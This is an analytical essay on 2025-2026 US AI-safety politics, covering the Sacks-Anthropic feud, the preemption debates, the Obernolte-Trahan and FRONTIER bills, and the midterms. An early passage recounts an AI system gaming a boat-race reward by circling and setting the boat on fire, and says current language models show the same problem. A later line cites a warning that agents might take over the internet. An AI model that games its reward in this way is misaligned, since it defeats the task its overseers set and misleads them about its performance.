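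Clark thought so partly because developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. He also said that Anthropic's latest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew it was a tool. His argument did not depend on whether the model was truly self-aware, he said. He recalled an AI system that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written about at OpenAI in 2016. It was supposed to win a boat race, but it drove in circles and repeatedly set the boat on fire because this earned more points. Clark saw the same problem in current language models. He added that these models were starting to write substantial pieces of the code for their successors.

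His policy advice was mild by comparison. He wanted AI developers to spend less time promoting their own theories of what might go wrong and more time listening to workers, social groups and religious leaders. He also wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not mention Trump or any particular bill. But he expected a crisis, and wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". That phrase was likely to alarm anyone who already suspected his motives.

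Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was harming startups.

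Few people who knew Clark believed he was pretending. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon called his sincerity obvious. Albergotti (2025), drawing on years of judging corporate claims, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Sincerity is a better defense against the charge of fear-mongering than against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can believe in a danger and still profit from the rules it recommends.

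The details of those rules are better evidence. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, including the startups it was said to harm, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The law may still give Anthropic a small advantage over large competitors, since Anthropic was already publishing such protocols, but it does not shut out newcomers.

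The claim about the states was even weaker. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that Anthropic had not originated the state bills and would have opposed most of them. It had asked California to weaken an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and then declined to endorse the result. The only state bill he could remember it endorsing outright was SB 53, which Sacks had praised a week earlier as a possible model for national law. But Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium, which gave Sacks a real grievance.

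Clark replied politely that working with startups had taught Anthropic the value of simple rules with a threshold to protect small companies. He agreed that transparency was best handled federally, compared it to the labels on food and medicine, and offered to work with Sacks's team.

Scott Wiener, the Democrat behind SB 53, also defended Anthropic. Sacks took this as proof that Wiener and Anthropic were working together to impose "the Left's vision of AI regulation". Wiener's support made it easier for Sacks to present a dispute about regulation as a partisan one. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, Sacks later wrote that Anthropic was not a "White House target" and attached a long list of the ways it had offended the administration.

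A week after the first attack, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, described how much the company and the administration agreed on. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and offered its models to federal agencies for $1. It had praised the AI Action Plan, hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and brought former Trump officials onto an advisory council. Amodei strongly agreed with Vance that AI would do both good and harm. He described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" on which Anthropic, like nearly the whole Senate, had respectfully disagreed.

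Amodei kept his policy positions. He defended SB 53 and wrote that the real danger to American leadership was the sale of advanced chips to China. He avoided mentioning that the administration had been allowing such sales, and cited two Republican senators who shared his view. He also presented studies to show that Anthropic's models were no more politically biased than others. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said that these were obvious positions for the head of an American AI company to hold, and that he was stating them because of Sacks's accusations.

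Amodei's statement did not change Sacks's mind. In August 2026 Sacks, by then out of office and co-hosting a podcast, was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). But the statement may have been meant for others in the administration and for Congress, and its effect on them is harder to judge.

Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI under Sacks, made a more careful criticism. He thought safety organisations had smart people doing good technical work but lacked intellectual diversity and humility about their biases. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10%, and why groups like Open Philanthropy funded most of the people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive. Mowshowitz replied that hardly anyone else would pay for such forecasts. He also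 noted that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Arvind Narayanan, one of the sceptics Krishnan wanted safety groups to engage with.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, conceded more. He agreed that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very early dates for AGI and very high estimates of doom, that its forecasters were not diverse enough, and that the field had influenced the Biden administration, some would say too much. Krishnan got a serious answer within days by raising points his opponents could admit were partly right.

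### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks shifted his attacks from Anthropic to effective altruist billionaires, claiming that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" they funded had spent $1 billion on propaganda. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt and a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

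Weiss-Blatt studies the tech industry and has long criticised people who warn of AI catastrophe. In a 2026 column, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objected to a film that gave them equal standing with other experts. She has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. By her count, these donors had given over $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source.

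Sacks was right that the money is concentrated. Otherwise, the dispute over Good Ventures' grants to the right would hardly have mattered. Two of the donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But the $1 billion includes money for research, so it is not a publicity budget. A list of groups with common funders also doesn't show that anyone directs them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the field was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested.

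Little evidence supports Sacks's main claim, that donors created the public's distrust. China and the United States differ in many ways that could explain the poll. A Pew survey published that autumn found more people concerned than excited about AI across 25 countries, and these donors have done little in most of them. Adelstein also noted that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. Paxton and the governors had likewise fought the moratorium for their own reasons.

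In August, technology companies and investors had pledged $200 million to two super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, to oppose politicians sceptical of AI. Sacks launched his own AI super PAC after leaving the White House.

In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff 2025), safety groups said Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. The documented harms that autumn came from OpenAI, which was demanding documents from nonprofits as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff had served him with a subpoena at home. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and recipients and legal experts quoted in *These nonprofits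 lobbied to regulate OpenAI* said the subpoenas looked like intimidation. There is no public record of a safety group losing money, staff or access that autumn because of Sacks's posts. Anthropic still had its federal contracts when Amodei replied, and its open conflict with the Pentagon came only in 2026.

### Whether to own the label

Sacks could allege hidden influence more easily because some people with links to effective altruism had been reluctant to mention them. Their reluctance had annoyed members of the movement well before he attacked it. In March 2025, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025) suggested that the company was distancing itself from effective altruism to protect its reputation, at the expense of transparency. Another critic drafted answers that Anthropic's staff could have given to reporters, such as one saying that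 an employee's husband was prominent in effective altruist circles but that she herself only donated to effective charities. A commenter on the EA Forum thought that people who hid their connection for fear of bad publicity were damaging the movement's reputation and leaving others to deal with the consequences.

Some people have respectable reasons to avoid the effective altruist label. One commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* compared using the label to being a known Yankees fan, whose prediction that the Yankees will win counts for less. Another wanted distance because of racism and sympathy for authoritarian views within the movement. In May 2025 *The soul of EA is in trouble* described a "tidal wave" of people who now said only that they worked on AI safety, partly because they wanted political alliances too large for a niche ideology. *You can just leave EA* advised anyone who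 kept having to explain how they differed from other effective altruists to consider whether the label still described them.

That is sound advice for people who have changed their minds, but it would not have protected them from Sacks. Weiss-Blatt traces grants, so a group funded by Open Philanthropy appears on her map whatever its staff call themselves. Disclosure is probably a better defence, because an opponent cannot expose what a group has already announced. For example, in the issue that covered Sacks's attack, Transformer told readers that the author of an article it recommended worked at Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder.

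Advocates also disagreed about whether to answer Sacks. Mowshowitz called his statements lies but urged readers not to "take the bait". He believed Sacks wanted to make a bipartisan issue partisan and that angry replies would help.

Sacks later accused Humans First, a safety group that appealed to conservatives, of being a front that effective altruists used to turn the right against the industry. One of its members, an effective altruist and a political conservative, wrote on the EA Forum that the movement should "fight back harder" against officials who smeared it. One commenter recommended showing how politically varied effective altruists are. Another preferred to win the respect of fair-minded outsiders such as Dean Ball, whose defence would carry more weight than the movement's own. This takes years, but it suits the movement because Sacks can dismiss its own denials as self-interested.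 The attack also showed a risk in Miller's strategy of reaching out to conservatives, which had given Sacks a new accusation to make.

Shakeel Hashim was more worried that safety advocates would betray their own allies. In October Ball and Anton Leicht proposed that advocates accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on the most advanced AI, even if this meant abandoning the child safety and labour groups that had helped defeat the moratorium. Hashim replied in *A deal not worth making* that this would confirm critics' view of safety advocates as "conniving and in bed with industry", and that nobody would join their next coalition. He favoured a narrower trade, in which federal law would override state law only on the safety of the most advanced systems.

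Hashim's case depends on the allies being willing to reciprocate, and by 2026 he was less sure that they were. In *AI populism's safety problem*, he reported that advocates had clashed in the North Carolina and California primaries with progressives who gave little weight to existential risk. He still thought populism might be the only way to get such risks onto the political agenda, but judged that the foundations of a lasting coalition "look shaky".

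## 2026: make a deal with Republicans or wait for Democrats

When Ball and Leicht suggested trading preemption for federal rules in October 2025, the administration was still hoping to get preemption without giving anything in return. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a team of Justice Department lawyers to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. But a president can't repeal a state's law by executive order, so the industry still needed Congress to override state laws, and advocates still had something to bargain with. Advocates couldn't rely on the states either. In the same week Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was cutting back the RAISE Act, her legislature's bill on the most advanced general-purpose AI models.

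### Why the White House turned towards oversight

Relations between the administration and Anthropic got much worse in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Amodei's list of shared aims, published four months earlier, had done little to protect the company.

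In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that at first only selected organisations could use it. *AISN #73*, a spring issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had quickly made AI safety more visible in Washington, and that American and Chinese leaders had discussed the subject in Beijing.

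In early June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system in which the government tests frontier models and gets early access to those with advanced cyber capabilities. He had pulled it at the last minute a week before. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credited its revival to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, along with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Sacks had led the attempts to block it, and by August he was no longer Trump's AI adviser. Ball thought the order was a mistake that prepared the way for licensing AI models, but he called it "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" inside the administration.

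That contingent did not come from the AI safety movement. In *The Flood*, an essay from the following month, Leicht doubted that Cairncross had ever been to Lighthaven, the venue that Habryka's Lightcone runs in Berkeley. These accounts suggest that a new model's abilities influenced officials more than lobbying did. The same abilities seem to have helped Anthropic. By June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos in offensive cyber operations, which Transformer took as a sign that the company's fight with the administration was easing.

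Advocates may have had some indirect influence. They had promoted government testing for years, and it was already in the AI Action Plan, so officials who wanted to respond quickly didn't have to invent a policy. But this gives little support to either those who had courted the administration or those who had opposed it.

The order also left a large gap around models that companies use internally before release. Dave Kasten, a policy specialist whose reaction Transformer collected, thought the order's 30-day review period was a reasonable compromise but was more concerned about this internal use. He noted that Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. Closing the gap with binding rules would take an act of Congress.

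### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

A possible basis for a deal emerged in Congress that same week. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Shakeel Hashim called it "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet".

The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and $100 million a year. It would have made frontier developers publish safety information, much as SB 53 does in California. Its most ambitious part would have had the center license independent auditors and required each frontier developer to hire one. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would take place twice a year and cover OpenAI,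 Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

Illinois had recently passed SB 315, a bill under which auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company with a poor plan could pass. Under the federal draft, auditors would also judge whether the company was doing enough about catastrophic risks and, if not, what it should do differently. But the company would not have to follow their advice, which was the weakness Green-Lowe had seen in Biden's order. A Trahan aide told Hashim that the version they introduced would make the auditor's recommendations binding. Hashim thought this would fulfil many advocates' biggest wishes.

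In return, states would lose the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate "deployment". The sponsors described this as a narrow limit on frontier safety laws. Many others disagreed, because the two categories overlap. A rule about how a chatbot treats children, for example, may in practice be a rule about how its developer trains it. Hashim thought the clause could override some child safety laws without an adequate federal replacement, and would stop states from gradually strengthening their frontier laws.

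House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it too. Democrats objected to preemption and also did not want to give Republicans a success just before the midterms. The Republican leadership was reportedly sceptical, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. The safety groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the draft. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) put it.

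On 23 July the sponsors tried again with a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. It would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a separate Senate bill with Ted Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. Sources quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* believed this bill was the only realistic chance of safety legislation before the election. By mid-September most members of Congress had left to campaign without agreeing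 on what to do.

### Take the deal or hold out

Leicht praised the June draft. He argued that passing it would start to build the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to do better would use up time the country might not have. Hashim, who had rejected Leicht's broader trade in October, was more sympathetic to this one. He agreed that waiting could do great harm, and pointed out that safety advocates had so far won nothing at the federal level.

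Leicht described the groups that refused as betting that each new offer from Congress would be better than the last, because AI was becoming more prominent and states were passing stronger laws. Illinois's bill went further than California's, which supports this view, but Hochul's retreat in New York shows that state laws don't always get stronger.

Expecting AGI soon is a reason both for and against the deal. Three years of preemption starting in late 2026 would have lasted until after Trump left office. Someone who expects AGI within that time would give up state action in the years that matter, but would get federal audits in those same years. The trade looks good only if the audits are binding, and in June that depended on an aide's assurance.

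Events in September strengthened both sides' arguments. *保安全还是保速度？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Amodei had called for slower development at the frontier and warned that in an extreme case AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, losing the months since June was a serious setback. But Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety rules. If the companies want federal rules anyway, advocates have less reason to accept preemption in exchange for them.

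### Leicht's warning about the coalition

*The Flood* is mainly about money. Leicht expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their firms went public, and he expected many of them to spend on AI politics. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, though OpenAI later postponed its listing. Leicht feared that the money would all pass through a few organisations already committed to one strategy.

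Those organisations had helped build the alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium. It included child safety groups, unions and populists of both parties, and Leicht thought it was very good at blocking things. But he argued that most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk, because they had not joined to get those rules. A safety group that relied on them therefore could not make the deal.

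As evidence, Leicht cited a campaign by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to Public First, a network of pro-safety political committees that Anthropic backs. The group ran advertisements against Trahan that left out what her draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht admitted that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He was more concerned that the next politician who cares about AI risk but disagrees with the coalition on copyright or privacy now expects to face similar advertisements.

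Trahan, at least, was not deterred, and she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after releasing the draft. In December she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver. Her example can't show how many others stayed away, and Leicht named none.

Leicht wanted many separate organisations, including some that could speak to Republicans, pro-technology moderates and the populist left in their own terms. He thought that if all the money came from one cluster that looked like effective altruism, opponents could easily campaign against it, as Sacks had done. He also thought that money spent on one fiercely contested race achieved little. Public First's side had spent $19 million backing Alex Bores, one of the candidates Brennan had recommended, in the New York primary, and Bores lost to the early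 favourite.

He fairly presented the opposing argument that Democrats will drive technology regulation, that no Democrat can win a majority against unions and child safety groups, and that a divided movement will therefore lose. Hashim's October warning about betraying allies is another reason to refuse a deal. Having more organisations helps with this only if those allies don't blame all of them for a deal one of them makes. Child safety groups that lost their state laws might not care which AI safety group had agreed to it.

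In practice, safety advocates had not given up on Republicans. Public First planned to spend money to support Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican whom the AI industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, also backed.

### Populists on the left

Waiting for Democrats has its own coalition problem. Hashim had worried that left-wing populists, like those on the right, might care too little about catastrophic risk. In the week of the June draft, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half of the major AI companies' stock for a public fund, and several Democrats were proposing taxes on data centres and AI use. These proposals would change who profits from AI but would not require anyone to test a model.

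The populist side is also divided. Labour unions, which had opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft alongside safety groups, helped defeat data centre restrictions in four states because their members build the centres. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists AI safety and AI populism as separate factions that both spent heavily on the midterms.

### The midterms

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, and won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

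AI probably did not decide the result. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. By Gage's count, safety and populist committees spent $44.4 million and tech-right committees spent $27.9 million. The two main populist committees opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Records like these are hard to interpret, because any group that had mostly opposed Republicans would have done well that night. The local votes are clearer evidence of opinion on AI itself. Of 41 ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry.

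In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expected Congress to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. He predicted mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, with narrower preemption. If this happens, the groups that held out will have been right, and the delay will have lasted less than a year.

But Democrats would still need Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can also veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which on Hashim's figures means 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans, even if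 every Democrat votes in favour.

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, thought the new Democratic majority was likely to fracture because its winning candidates were very different from one another and had little consensus.

Trump's position was unclear. In September, after the calls for a slowdown, he treated limits on AI as a danger to America's lead over China and dismissed warnings of existential risk as a "HOAX", according to an NPR report that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. But by mid-October he had an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

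Hashim hoped that defeat would make Trump blame his advisers and sign something he would once have refused. That is possible, since Trump had reversed his position on the June order within a week. People who can talk to this White House are therefore still useful, even to advocates who spent the year waiting for Democrats.

### Stopping AI or choosing who leads

With a stronger law possible, advocates were also arguing about their goals. Hiscott and Hendrycks described a dispute between those who wanted to persuade developers to stop advancing AI and those who wanted to keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

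The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) had just defended the second course as a backup in the LessWrong post *Against SURA*. He still favoured working for a global pause. If that failed, he wanted companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so they could spend their lead on safety research before building superintelligence. He objected to advocates who told such companies, and countries, to stop regardless of what their rivals did, without a plan for what would happen if the race continued.

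Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted that a global pause might well not happen, but thought reasonable calls to stop would help even then. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, and that in a better version a company would pause training, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed.

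This disagreement affects what each side would ask of Congress. Audits like those in the FRONTIER Act suit people who want careful companies to stay in front. Those who want development to stop need a regulator that can refuse approval, and they have more use for blunt allies. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argued that regulating AI too little is far more dangerous than regulating it too much, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. On that view, the populists may already have done more than the safety bills. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. But most people who voted for such limits probably weren't thinking about superintelligence, and a company that builds its data centres abroad instead will be no more careful with its models.
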